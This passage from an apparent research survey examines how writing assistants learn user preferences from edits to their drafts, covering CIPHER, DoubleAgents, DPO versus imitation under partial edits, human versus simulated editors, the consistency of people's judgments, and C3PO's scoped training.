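|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Stock greeting | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Warmth | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Background detail | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.15 | 0 |

If the user dislikes the greeting and cut the rest only because of the talk in the corridor, the one-at-a-time rule is right, and the all-at-once rule would make the next email shorter, colder and vaguer for no reason. If the user also likes short emails, the one-at-a-time rule misses that at first but can learn it from the next edit. The next draft has no greeting to delete, so if the user halves that one too, length becomes the largest change and the rule adjusts its weight. The rule therefore delays learning about smaller changes until the user makes them again.

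The result depends heavily on how the system measures each feature. Suppose it records the greeting as a share of the draft's words instead of as present or absent. The greeting is 7 of 80 words, so its change is only −0.09. Length now has the larger change, −0.40, so the system attributes the edit to length and the greeting returns next week. Losey and colleagues scale their features to be equally sensitive, but there is no agreed scale for comparing one greeting with 40 words.

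The confidence estimate can be applied to text edits if the number of changed words replaces the force of a push. Suppose the user reworks 30 words of a later email into 20 to add an apology for the short notice, and the system has no feature for apologies. The smallest edit that makes the text 10 words shorter is to delete 10 words, but this edit changed 30, so the difference of squares is 900 − 100 = 800. For a user who deletes 10 words and replaces one other, the difference is 121 − 100 = 21, so β̂ is about 38 times higher than for the apology edit. If w is 0.05 for the apology edit, the weight on length moves by −0.0025 instead of −0.05.

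The effort a user puts into an edit can suggest that a feature is missing from the list, but not that a fact is missing from the context. In the original email, deleting 40 words is the easiest way to get a 40-word email without a greeting, so the known features explain the edit perfectly and w is as high as it can be. But the talk in the corridor would have led to exactly the same edit.

Text also differs from robot motion in having no fixed list of features. A language model can name new ones after seeing an edit, such as "apologizes for short notice". This removes the problem of the missing feature but weakens the safeguard, because no edit looks unexplained if the model can always invent a description that fits. However, some changes to text are easier to separate than changes to a path. A system can consider the deleted greeting apart from the rest because it is a distinct stretch of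 words. But cutting a single sentence of explanation still changes length, warmth and detail together.

### Changing what the person can alter

Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to restrict what the person can change. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (October 2026), Ngui, McBeth and Amato keep the robot's motion fixed and replay it while the person moves objects in a virtual scene until the motion is acceptable. Dragging the robot's arm away from a laptop would also lengthen the arm's path and change its posture, but dragging the laptop away changes neither, so the reason for the edit must have to do with the laptop.

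In one experiment, a robot had to avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. When trained on corrections to the robot's path, all the models learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood, rather than the laptop specifically. When trained on edits to the scene, a model that represents each object's position relative to the robot's hand came close to the correct rule. Two models that had to learn such relations marked too wide an area as forbidden, and an older method without enough information about the scene failed.

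Moving an object shows which object matters but not which of its properties matter. The person might mind a cup near a laptop only if the cup is open. So Ngui and colleagues also gave their models examples in which the robot carried a closed cup and the person had no preference. With these examples, two of the models learned almost perfectly that a closed cup doesn't need to be kept away from the laptop. The researchers produced all the corrections themselves and have not yet run a user study, so it is unknown how readily people would teach a robot this way.

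For email, the equivalent would be to keep the wording fixed and let the user vary the occasion. If the user rejects the 80-word draft for a colleague but accepts the same draft for a client, the wording cannot explain the difference. But few people would do the extra work of sorting recipients just to teach a system.

### Corrections, missing information and style

With ordinary edits, a system can at least sort the changes by their apparent purpose. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) surveys research on edit intentions, meaning writers' goals when they revise, and compares 24 schemes for classifying them. A common scheme first separates surface edits, which keep the meaning, from edits that change it. Surface edits include fluency (fixing grammar and spelling) and formatting. Edits that change the meaning include elaboration (adding information), verification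 (correcting facts or adding citations) and simplification (removing redundancy or complexity).

Changing a wrong meeting time in the email would be verification, which is not evidence of the user's taste. Adding that the colleague should bring the budget would be elaboration, and the system could not have written it without knowing about the budget. Replacing a block of text with a bulleted list would be formatting, which is a much better candidate for a lasting preference. These labels are only a first guess at which edits reflect a preference, because a writer who fixes a spelling mistake is following a standard that nearly everyone shares.

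The scheme also classifies the most important change, cutting the email from 80 words to 40, as simplification, which it counts as a change in meaning. A system that learned only from surface edits would therefore miss a preference for short emails, which is among the most useful things it could learn.

Software has to match the sentences of the two versions and find what changed within them before it can label the changes, and mistakes at this stage carry over into the labels. Lan and colleagues give the example of a writer who replaces "went on to conduct" with "performed". A comparison of character strings marks the whole phrase as deleted, while one that takes meaning into account shows that the writer dropped "went on to" and replaced "conduct" with "performed". Only dropping "went on to" suggests that the writer prefers concise prose.

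Most of the research also assigns one intention to each edit, and Lan and colleagues list edits with several intentions as an open problem. The one-at-a-time rule makes the same assumption, which can be roughly checked against Kikuta's study of edit requests in real chat logs. A language model split each request into separate requirements, each with a target and a change. About half of the requests contained one requirement, and so fit the assumption. A third contained two, and the rest contained three or more. Direct edits may combine more changes, since a user editing by hand can change a second thing without writing another instruction.

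### A filter that ignores content

The email assistant in *DoubleAgents* does a simple version of this sorting. Its prompt for email edits, described earlier, instructs the model to ignore changes of content. A separate prompt, for edits to the assistant's plans, takes content into account. For example, if the user removes two people from a list of speakers to contact, the model records who they were and what the remaining people have in common. Both prompts instruct the model not to guess at motives. When the assistant drafts a later email, it receives the recorded style edits and an instruction to consider whether they suit the new recipient.

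A walkthrough of the system shows why the filter has to treat the parts of an edit separately. Lee, a fictional student organizing a seminar, corrects the inconsistent date format in an invitation and adds that his advisor recommended the speaker. The system uses his date format in the next invitation, to a different professor, without being told again. If the filter could only keep or discard whole edits, it would have had to either lose the date format or keep the remark about the advisor.

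Ten people tried the system over two days with simulated speakers. One of them noticed that changes to greetings, closings and phrasing carried over, and so made fewer edits the second time. The average rating for effort fell from 3.20 to 1.88 out of 7, a difference just short of statistical significance. The participants were also getting used to the system and had built up templates and rules for it, which may also have reduced effort. The researchers did not test the filter separately, so how often it misclassifies an edit is unknown.

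Kikuta found a gap between requests that introduced new information and those that did not, which is better evidence for the idea behind the filter. Overall, the best model's five guesses included the user's actual request 47% of the time. Success fell from 66% for requests with one requirement to 13% for those with three or more. Five fixed, popular guesses, such as "make it shorter and more concise", matched 17% of requests, so some edits reflect what users generally want and reveal little about the individual user.

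Kikuta then trained a second model to judge when the guesses were good enough to show. At one setting, this raised the best model's success rate from 47% to 62%, but the system showed suggestions 72% less often and kept only 37% of the correct ones. A version of this second model that was given the conversation but not the guesses did slightly better than chance, so it is hard to tell from the conversation alone whether the system could predict the next edit.

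However, an edit that nobody could have foreseen may still reflect a preference rather than new facts. The models in this study had no record of the user's earlier conversations. The best model often failed to predict even requests that introduced no new information, and personal taste may explain some of those failures. The category of new information also includes new goals and constraints, and a constraint such as "Keep it under 100 words" may well express a lasting preference.

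### Preferences within content edits

The main objection to ignoring content is that some content edits express lasting preferences, as when a user adds the room number to every invitation. Lee's remark about his advisor may be another example. The remark itself applies to only one invitation, but Lee may want to tell every speaker who recommended them. In a real deployment of DoubleAgents, one organizer stressed that invitations should make speakers feel special, and a personal remark like Lee's is an obvious way to do that.

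The objection holds for kinds of content but not for particular facts. A system should not repeat the advisor's recommendation in the next invitation, but it could learn that Lee likes to mention recommendations. However, most content edits could support a generalization like this, and many of those generalizations would be false.

It helps to check whether the system had the information when it wrote the draft. If it did, a user who adds or deletes that information is correcting how much the draft includes. Suppose the draft told a colleague that the meeting moved because someone had double-booked the room, and the user deleted the explanation. The deletion is evidence that the user wants less background, or that this colleague already knew the reason. If the system had the reason but left it out, and the user added it, the edit is evidence that the user wants more background.

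When a user adds something the system could not have known, the addition is much weaker evidence that they want more detail. A doctor who adds an observation that the software never received is not asking for longer notes in general. A system that treated every addition as a preference for detail would pad its next draft with whatever information it had, or make some up.

Such additions can still show a habit if the same kind recurs. If Lee names a recommender in one invitation after another, the system can infer that he wants a sentence naming one, but it can't infer the next name. It can at most leave a blank in the draft for him to fill.

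## What do small edits, untouched drafts and inconsistent editors reveal?

A user who leaves a passage alone may like it, may not have noticed it, or may have noticed something wrong and not bothered to fix it. So the user didn't necessarily approve of the 40 words they left unchanged in the email about the meeting.

In the worked example, a greeting kept in the formal letter favoured the colleagues-only preference over the lasting one by 4.5 to 1, on the assumption that the user read the opening of the letter. If the chance of this was only one half, the probability of a deletion falls from 0.8 to 0.4 under the lasting preference, and from 0.1 to 0.05 under the colleagues-only preference. The kept greeting then favours the colleagues-only preference by just 0.95 to 0.6, or about 1.6 to 1, and the final probability of the lasting preference is 0.32 instead of 0.15.

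Inattention weakens the evidence from what users keep but not from what they change, because someone who edits an opening has presumably read it. If the user had deleted the greeting from the letter, the ratio would be 0.4 to 0.05, still 8 to 1. As with the two hurried deletions, a long run of kept greetings adds little if the user skims every letter.

### What people leave in

The people who revised model-written drafts for Baumler and colleagues had good reason to read closely, since they had to spend at least two minutes on each text and had heard that a bonus depended on keeping a consistent style. They still left in many words they hardly used themselves. "Exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" each appeared about 20 to 50 times in the drafts and at most once in everything the participants wrote unaided. The drafts contained about three times as many words as the unaided writing,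 but that explains only a small part of the difference. Participants had 15 to 30 chances to remove each of these words and did so about twice. They removed em dashes, which many people now associate with AI, more readily, but still took out only 23%.

Participants nevertheless rated their revised texts as just as representative of their own style as the texts they had written alone. Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may not have noticed the remaining traces of the model, or may have noticed them but not considered them relevant to their style. Neither the study nor a system that sees only the revised text can distinguish between these explanations.

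In an exploratory analysis, when participants gave personal style less than the top rating for a task, their edits moved the text only about half as far from the model's style. The same person may therefore put less effort into editing a text they care less about, and leave more unwanted wording in it.

The changes that participants made were more individual than the wording they kept. After editing, texts by different people resembled each other more than they resembled each writer's own unaided work, and what they had in common came from the model. A system that learns from whole revised texts would therefore learn much of its own style as if it were the user's, and this problem gets worse once the system stores its guesses. The difference between the draft and the revised text is a better guide to the person. These findings depend on software that measures style. The texts also contained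 invented details and were never sent, and people may edit more thoroughly when writing to a real recipient.

### Learning from partial edits

Misra and colleagues work out mathematically how a system can learn from users who fix only part of what they dislike. Their target is an ideal way of drafting, π*. If c(x, y) is the average edit cost of draft y, and π_ref is the model that wrote the original drafts, then π* gives each text a probability proportional to

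π_ref(y | x) · exp(−c(x, y)/β).

So π* favours texts that the user would hardly change, among those that the original model might plausibly write. A smaller β puts more weight on edit cost, and a larger one keeps π* closer to the original model. The theory then has three parts:

1. The balance equation says that for any two texts y and y′, q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x). If π* gives the 40-word email four times the probability of the 80-word draft, the user must be four times as likely to turn the draft into the short email as to do the reverse.
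2. From any draft, the user has at least a probability γ_min, greater than zero, of producing the ideal text, meaning the one that π* rates most probable.
3. The contraction lemma follows from these two assumptions. If q∘π is the distribution of revised texts when the system drafts according to π, then ‖q∘π − π*‖ ≤ (1 − γ_min) ‖π − π*‖. The distance here is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts.

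The proof of the lemma first considers a system that already drafts according to π*. By the balance equation, edits from y to y′ would be exactly as common as edits from y′ to y, so the revised texts would also follow π*. The lemma therefore compares revised texts that started from π with revised texts that started from π*. In both collections, at least a share γ_min of the edits end at the ideal text whatever the draft was. That share is the same in both and cancels out, so only the remaining 1 − γ_min can differ.

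Suppose the original model is 0.8 away from π*. If γ_min is 0.5, the revised texts are at most 0.4 away. If γ_min is 0.05, because the user usually fixes just one thing, the revised texts are only guaranteed to be within 0.76.

This is why imitation works less well when edits are partial. Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to give the revised texts a high probability. With unlimited data, the model would learn to write exactly like those texts, so its writing would be as far from the ideal as they are. Misra and colleagues' bound on the error of imitation includes a term that grows with 1 − γ_min and with the original model's distance from π*, and no amount of data removes it.

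Preference learning uses the same edits differently. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the model to raise the probability of each revised text relative to its draft. It needs the edit to be an improvement, but the result can still be far from ideal. The balance equation makes this exact. A given pair of texts can arise because the system drafted y and the user turned it into y′, or the other way round. Among all the cases with this pair, the probability that the user ended at y′ is

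σ([c(x, y) − c(x, y′)]/β), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Over many pairs, the direction of the edits therefore shows which texts would need less further editing, even if none is close to ideal. The error bound for DPO does not contain γ_min. The bound requires the logged pairs to cover the kinds of text that the trained model might write, and DPO needs more examples as that coverage gets worse. The bound also depends on the balance equation, which Misra and colleagues assume but did not test on human editors.

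The methods also treat untouched drafts differently. Imitation treats an untouched draft as a text to copy. Misra and colleagues also analyse a method that learns to predict edit cost and gives untouched drafts the best possible score. When a user barely changes a draft, CIPHER keeps the preference description used to write it. DPO learns nothing from an untouched draft because the two texts it compares are identical and their terms cancel. If users leave drafts unedited because they are in a hurry, DPO only loses data, while the other methods treat the lack of edits as satisfaction.

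A user's haste can distort what a system learns even if the balance equation holds. Suppose a user ignores nine drafts out of ten and edits the tenth as carefully as before. Every probability of turning one text into a different one falls to a tenth of its old value, so the ratios in the equation stay the same. But γ_min and the average edit costs also fall to a tenth, so π* stays the same only if β falls to a tenth too. The theory assumes that the system has the correct β. A system that kept the old value would treat the low costs as mild preferences and stay too close to the original model.

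### Strong and weak editors in simulation

Misra and colleagues tested their predictions on email and summary tasks adapted from Gao and colleagues. All the users were simulated. One language model, Qwen 3 32B, edited drafts by a smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, to fit a hidden list of preferences that depended on the kind of source document. The same ideal text would satisfy every user with a given list, but a "strong" user applied the whole list to every draft, while a "weak" user applied only some of the preferences, picked at random.

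The researchers trained models on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails from one type of user. They measured how much the strong user changed 200 new drafts. The table gives the average edit distance divided by draft length, so lower is better and values can exceed 1.

| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
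|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference learning (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives in one model | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation behaved as the theory predicts. On summaries, it nearly halved the editing when it learned from the strong user but hardly helped with the weak one. The size of this gap is uncertain because the three training runs with the weak user's summaries varied widely (±0.19). On emails, the gap was small for imitation, and preference learning did equally well with either user's edits.

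On summaries, however, preference learning from the strong user's edits did worse than no training, 1.08 against 0.95. It also did worse when a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the user at test time, 0.97 against 0.85. The theory doesn't explain why more complete edits should lead to worse drafts. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetition before scoring. This repetition may be part of the reason, but models trained on both objectives also tended to repeat themselves, and they produced the best summaries in the table.

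No method was best in every case. Training one model on both objectives worked very well for summaries, but for the weak user's emails it did no better than leaving the model unchanged. The last method in the table picks one of the trained models for each new draft and gradually favours those whose drafts need little editing. It was never the best, but it came within 0.09 of the best score in every column, so it is probably the safest of the five for a developer who doesn't know how thoroughly the users edit.

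The weak user is an optimistic model of a lazy person because it picks preferences at random, so every preference eventually shows up in the edits. Real people may overlook the same things every time, as the surviving "exploring" and "guiding" suggest. More data doesn't help with these oversights, and they aren't faults under the theory, which defines the ideal text by edit cost. Wording that the user never changes is therefore ideal by definition, even if the user would dislike it once someone pointed it out.

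### When people replace the simulated editor

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) describes similar experiments with a simulated editor and with people. In the simulation, OpenAI's GPT-4o summarized 20 short Wikipedia articles and played the editor, who had to make each summary suit one of four audiences, such as young children watching television or busy managers. The simulated editor first judged whether a summary was already suitable and revised it only if it wasn't. Without that step, it rewrote even suitable summaries.

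They compared two methods of inference with a baseline that learned nothing. In-context learning added the five most recent drafts and their revised versions to the model's instructions as examples. Rolling preferences kept a written list of the user's preferences and updated it after each edit. The main measure was BERTScore, an automatic estimate of how similar two texts are in meaning, and it tracked edit distance almost perfectly.

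Both methods beat the baseline after a single edit, but their performance did not change significantly between the second summary and the last. For managers, the baseline did about as well as both methods, apparently because GPT-4o's usual style was already close to what the model treats as suitable for managers.

For the human study, Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 people and assigned each to one method and one audience, either children or managers. They asked each person to revise ten summaries, and 64 people finished. They excluded 18 who took under five minutes, too little time to read everything, and another 16 who left the first summary untouched, which they took as a sign that those people were not trying. That left 30 people: 9 with the baseline, 13 with in-context learning and 8 with rolling preferences.

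Neither the baseline group nor the in-context learning group improved significantly from the first summary to the last. The rolling preferences group did (p = 0.003), but Gröner and Chiou did not attribute this to the method. Everyone in that group seemed to be cutting sentences with little or no rephrasing, and some of the answers showed signs of fatigue. People make fewer changes as they tire, so smaller edits do not necessarily mean that the drafts are improving. The method also made people wait longer for each summary, which may have driven away those who cared most about the task. Gröner and Chiou concluded that inferring preferences had brought no benefit and was not worth the extra computation, which contradicts their own simulation.

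They attribute the contradiction to how the simulated editor wrote. Its styles were more extreme and consistent than people's, and it was not subject to fatigue, so its preferences were easy to infer from one example. Its revised summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, against 88 for people's, and scored higher on a standard readability test. People mostly made a text acceptable by cutting it. Unusually, one participant rewrote a summary about an emoji app in a loose, chatty voice and added 13 emojis. GPT-4o had not inferred that informal style from the earlier edits.

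The inferred preferences were often poor as well. In one case a participant shortened a summary about Google's NotebookLM for the children's programme, cutting the release dates and the types of user. From this one edit the system inferred eleven preferences, including the present tense and a "lack of imagery or figurative language". The draft had contained no imagery, but the model had been prompted to infer preferences from changes the user had made "(or not made)", so it recorded a dislike of imagery for a programme that was supposed to be exciting and fun. In another case the system correctly recorded that a user had shortened the text significantly, but not how long the text was before or after, so the later summaries did not get shorter.

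The study is too small to show that inference doesn't help people. With groups of 8 to 13, a moderate improvement could easily go undetected. The simulation compared each method with the baseline, while the human analysis compared each group's first summary with its last, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Both methods were simplified versions of published ones and left out the step that looks up edits from similar contexts. All the drafts came from one model. The participants were writing for an assigned audience, for payment or course credit, and were told not to take too long, so they had less reason to get the text right than someone editing an email they are about to send.

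Another weakness is that the study excluded more than half of the people who finished it. Gröner and Chiou reran the analysis with the 16 people who had left the first summary untouched, and the rolling preferences group was again the only one to improve. But they could not tell whether those 16 were careless or content with the summary.

Before editing, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how well the summary suited its audience. These ratings are a rare check on whether small edits mean approval. Across one person's summaries, the rating and the edit distance correlated at only −0.32, so the amount of editing accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. People often changed little in summaries they had rated poorly, or a lot in ones they had rated well.

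Data from chat logs also suggest that simulated users make inference look easier than it is. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, asked annotators to check the traits and preferences a language model had inferred about users. The annotators found an additional 22% of the inferences problematic when the conversations were real instead of synthetic. The most common fault was overgeneralization, such as deciding that someone "is learning French" because they once asked for a translation.

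### Would the same person make the same edit twice?

A user might delete a greeting on Monday and leave an identical one alone on Thursday. How much one edit reveals about a lasting preference depends heavily on how often this happens, but there seems to be no published study in which people edited the same draft twice. Even for ratings, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the most widely used collections of human feedback rarely have the same person rate the same answer again.

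The closest measurement, from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), is of how consistently people choose between two finished answers. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

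A simple model turns these figures into weights of evidence. Suppose a person has a fixed leaning on each pair and follows it with probability p each time, independently. Leaving ties aside, two choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 68% agreement gives p = 0.8, which happens to be the probability the worked example assumed for a user acting on a preference. A choice of "much better" would favour one leaning over the other by about 5.5 to 1, and a choice of "slightly better" by only 2.4 to 1. These are rough numbers from ten people, and editing may well be less consistent than choosing between finished texts. Edits also lack a label showing how much the user cares.

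Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100. When one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by 15 points or more about 20% of the time. One person gave the same reply to "Hello", a plain offer of help, scores of 10, 50 and 100.

Of 44 such conflicts over identical exchanges, Ghafouri and colleagues class 57% as "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people with no real opinion, and another 32% as preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For instance, a neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive the next. However, this classification depends partly on the researchers' view of which content could give anyone a reason for a preference. They class every conflict over generic content, including greetings,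 as a non-attitude, but the PersonaMail participant who always replaced a stock greeting clearly had an opinion about it.

How consistently people repeat their own judgments also depends on what they are asked to judge. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who rated the similarity of the same two texts again after a long delay changed their ratings by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity, and their new scores correlated with their old ones at only 0.58 and 0.42. Their new scores agreed more closely with each other, at 0.68, so their standards had probably shifted in the same direction.

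Some of the inconsistency is predictable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) followed 404 people who faced the same moral choices about patients in at least three sessions. Their answers were less stable when a choice involved more tradeoffs, and somewhat less stable among people who took longer to decide. If editing works the same way, a correction made after long hesitation is a less reliable guide to the user's next correction than an immediate deletion.

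Editing involves deciding both where to change a text and what to change it to, and people may be more consistent about one than the other. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's function three times, weeks or months apart. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but often changed the labels. By analogy, a user might reliably edit the same sentence but change it differently each time, though one expert's reading of myths is very weak evidence for that.

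Professional editors disagree more about which passages to change than about how to change them. In *Towards Automated Document Revision* (2022), three editors independently revised the same 64 documents. When they changed the same passage, they made the same kind of correction about 80% of the time. But their agreement on which passages to change was only about 0.3, so one editor often left a sentence untouched that another corrected.

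## How do methods decide where an inferred preference applies?

Once a system has inferred that the user wanted the stock greeting removed, it must decide which later drafts should omit it. CIPHER, Gao and colleagues' algorithm, set the pattern for automating this choice. It stores each inferred preference with the context it came from and reuses it in similar contexts.

### How CIPHER works

In each round, CIPHER takes these steps:

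1. It converts the context x_t into a list of numbers, φ(x_t), using a small language model (MPNET or BERT) that gives texts with similar content similar numbers.
2. It finds the k stored contexts closest to φ(x_t), measured by the angle between the lists, and retrieves their preference descriptions. The experiments used k = 1 and k = 5.
3. If k is more than 1, it asks a large language model to merge the retrieved descriptions into one, f_t.
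4. It writes the draft y_t from x_t and f_t.
5. If the edit cost is at most a tolerance δ, it counts the draft as approved and stores f_t with φ(x_t).
6. If the edit cost exceeds δ, it asks the language model which preference best explains the change from y_t to y′_t, and stores the answer with φ(x_t).

Without the tolerance δ, a model that has to explain an almost empty edit will infer that the user has no preferences, when the draft may have succeeded because it followed them. But if δ is too large, CIPHER can miss a preference. Deleting only the seven-word greeting changes about 7 tokens, so with a tolerance of 10, CIPHER would count the draft as approved and learn nothing about the greeting.

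None of these steps specifies a scope, so a preference applies wherever the search retrieves it. If CIPHER stores "concise, no greeting" with the email about the moved meeting, it will probably retrieve that description for next week's email about another meeting. For a condolence note, it will retrieve a different description if the memory holds a closer match.

### Two hundred rounds with a simulated user

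Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarizing documents and writing emails from notes, with 200 rounds of each. GPT-4 simulated a user whose preferences depended on the kind of source document. For example, the preferred summary was a story for young children if the source was a news article, and brief bullet points if it was a Wikipedia page. CIPHER received the documents without labels identifying their kind.

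The comparison included two methods that learn one preference for all contexts. One infers it from the first five edits and then stops learning, while the other infers it again in every round from all past edits. Another method gives the model the five most similar past edits as examples instead of a description of the preference. The table gives the total edit cost in tokens, averaged over three runs.

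| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference, from the first five edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference, from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five most similar past edits as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, k = 5, MPNET | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

Methods that learned a single preference made the user edit summaries 20% to 35% more than learning nothing did, although the higher figure varied a lot between runs. The same methods reduced editing on emails by 14% to 21%. This is probably because the email preferences have more in common, while the summary preferences conflict. For example, a summary written as a fairy tale is hard to edit into bullet points. The harm from applying a preference too widely therefore depends on how much the user's wishes differ between contexts.

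CIPHER reduced editing by about 32% on summaries and by 73% on emails in its best version for that task (k = 5 with BERT, 8,391 tokens). Its output still needed about five times as much editing as that of a system that knew the true preference. On summaries, its most common failure was missing part of the preference when explaining an edit, such as the wish for short sentences. This error occurred before the method had to decide where the preference applied.

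Gao and colleagues also checked whether each inferred description resembled the true preference for its kind of document more than those for other kinds. For the version in the table, it did in 48% of summaries (20% by chance) and 47% of emails (25% by chance).

The search worked much better on summaries than on emails. Between 66% and 82% of the contexts it retrieved for summaries came from the right kind of document, compared with about 26% for emails, which is almost exactly what picking at random would give. Finding the right contexts therefore can't explain much of the large improvement on emails. The method that shows past edits as examples depends on the same kind of search, and on emails it did no better than learning nothing. CIPHER's approval step may have helped instead, because it keeps descriptions that led to little editing.

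The email figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. With k = 1, CIPHER reuses the description from the nearest context, so its descriptions should fit the current kind of email about as often as the search finds an email of that kind. Yet the reported accuracy for k = 1 is 44% with MPNET and 49% with BERT. The figures for summaries are better evidence that retrieval by context works.

People took part only in a small evaluation of the summaries. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of texts, and by majority vote CIPHER beat the method that shows past edits in 11 of them. It won only about a quarter of its comparisons with the system that knew the true preference. Three other people edited a mix of 20 summaries from CIPHER and that system. They changed an average of 211 tokens in CIPHER's summaries and left 60% of those summaries untouched, compared with 98 tokens and 77% for the other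 system.

All these people judged or edited according to a preference the researchers had assigned. The evaluation therefore gives evidence of the quality of CIPHER's drafts, but it doesn't test whether the algorithm can infer a person's own preferences. In the human study by Gröner and Chiou, simpler inference methods brought no clear benefit.

### What the design takes for granted

CIPHER treats one edit as enough to create a local rule, but the rule can apply more widely because the search returns the nearest stored contexts, however different they are from the current one. If the email to the colleague is the only text in memory and the user next writes to a client, CIPHER retrieves the preference from the email to the colleague. With k = 5, the first few drafts draw on everything the user has done so far.

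Merging five descriptions protects against some errors, because the model keeps only what most of them share, but it also tends to make preferences more general. When some of the retrieved descriptions mentioned "second-person narrative" and others only "narrative", the merged version often left out "second-person". Words from one context also appeared in descriptions for another. In round 199, the description for movie reviews was "Concise, Structured Q&A with Whimsical Clarity", although the simulated user wanted reviews to be direct and concise. The model often inferred "whimsical" from edits to the news stories for children.

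The design also assumes that texts with similar content call for similar preferences. This is roughly true in the benchmark, because the user's preferences depend on the source and a news story usually reads differently from a research abstract. But for Wikipedia pages on topics close to news or film, the method sometimes retrieved news articles or movie reviews.

Ordinary emails can break the assumption. Two messages about a moved meeting, one to a colleague and one to a client, have almost the same content. If the user's preferred greeting depends on the recipient, the search will treat the two contexts as close when it should separate them. A designer could give the recipient more weight in φ, but would have to know in advance that the recipient, rather than some other feature, determines where the preference applies.

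### Writing the scope into the description

A system can also record in words where a preference applies. CIPHER's prompt makes this less likely because it shows the model only the draft and the revised text, without the notes behind them, and asks for the user's "generic preference". The model is likely to answer "concise, no greeting" even if the edit contained a clue that the user was writing to a friend.

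Other systems handle the qualifier differently:

- *DRACULA* (2026), which concerns the actions people want a research assistant to take, has a model infer five rules per user. The prompt tells the model to decide whether each rule is general or tied to certain queries, but to give general rules priority.
- *MAESTRO* (2026) describes a movie-booking assistant whose prompt requires the model to keep any qualifier, because dropping it "turns a conditional preference into an unconditional one".
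- The video-editing system in *Designing with Cinematic Language* (2026) accumulates evidence for a preference only from decisions that involved similar intentions and similar footage.
- *DoubleAgents*, as described earlier, records the occasion of each edit.

At the other extreme, the rolling list of preferences that Gröner and Chiou tested did not limit where each preference applied. Its prompt instructed the model to "closely follow and strongly emphasize" every entry, whatever the next text was about.

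When a system has seen only one edit, storing the occasion along with the inferred preference is safer, because the system can apply the preference more broadly later but can't recover an occasion it never stored.

### Training a model to respect a scope

Even when a user states where a preference applies, a model may apply it elsewhere. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *RLVF*, using one-sentence instructions such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". When they put such an instruction in the prompt of Mistral 7B, a small model of the time, the model followed it where it applied but also changed its answers to unrelated requests.

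Their remedy, C3PO, uses GPT-4 to turn the sentence into training data. Suppose the feedback is to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone. GPT-4 writes in-scope requests, such as asking for a basic queue in Python. It also writes near-scope requests, which look related but shouldn't trigger the rule, such as asking whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. An existing dataset supplies out-of-scope requests, such as asking when the Haitian revolution began.

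For each in-scope request, the original model π₀ writes an answer y⁻ and then revises it to follow the feedback, which gives y⁺. For the other requests, it only writes its usual answer y. The new model, π_θ, then trains on

L_C3PO = L_DPO(D_in) + λ₁ L_SFT(D_out) + λ₂ L_SFT(D_near).

The first term is DPO, the preference-learning objective described earlier:

L_DPO = −E log σ( log[π_θ(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π_θ(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

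The other two terms are imitation losses, L_SFT = −E log π_θ(y|x). Because y is the original model's own answer, imitating it preserves the model's behaviour where the feedback doesn't apply. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ control how strongly these terms constrain the model.

The researchers tested the method on 100 pieces of feedback, half written by them and half by GPT-4. One score, at most 1, measured how much better the new answers followed the feedback where it applied. The other measured how much the feedback changed answers in the same respect where it didn't apply, so lower is better.

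| Method | Improvement in scope | Change outside scope |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reasoning about scope first | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Preference learning (DPO) alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

When the model was asked to reason about whether the feedback applied, it made half as many unwanted changes but also lost much of the wanted improvement, while C3PO lost less of that improvement. Stephan and colleagues also found that they could train on two pieces of feedback separately and add both sets of weight changes to the model with almost no loss.

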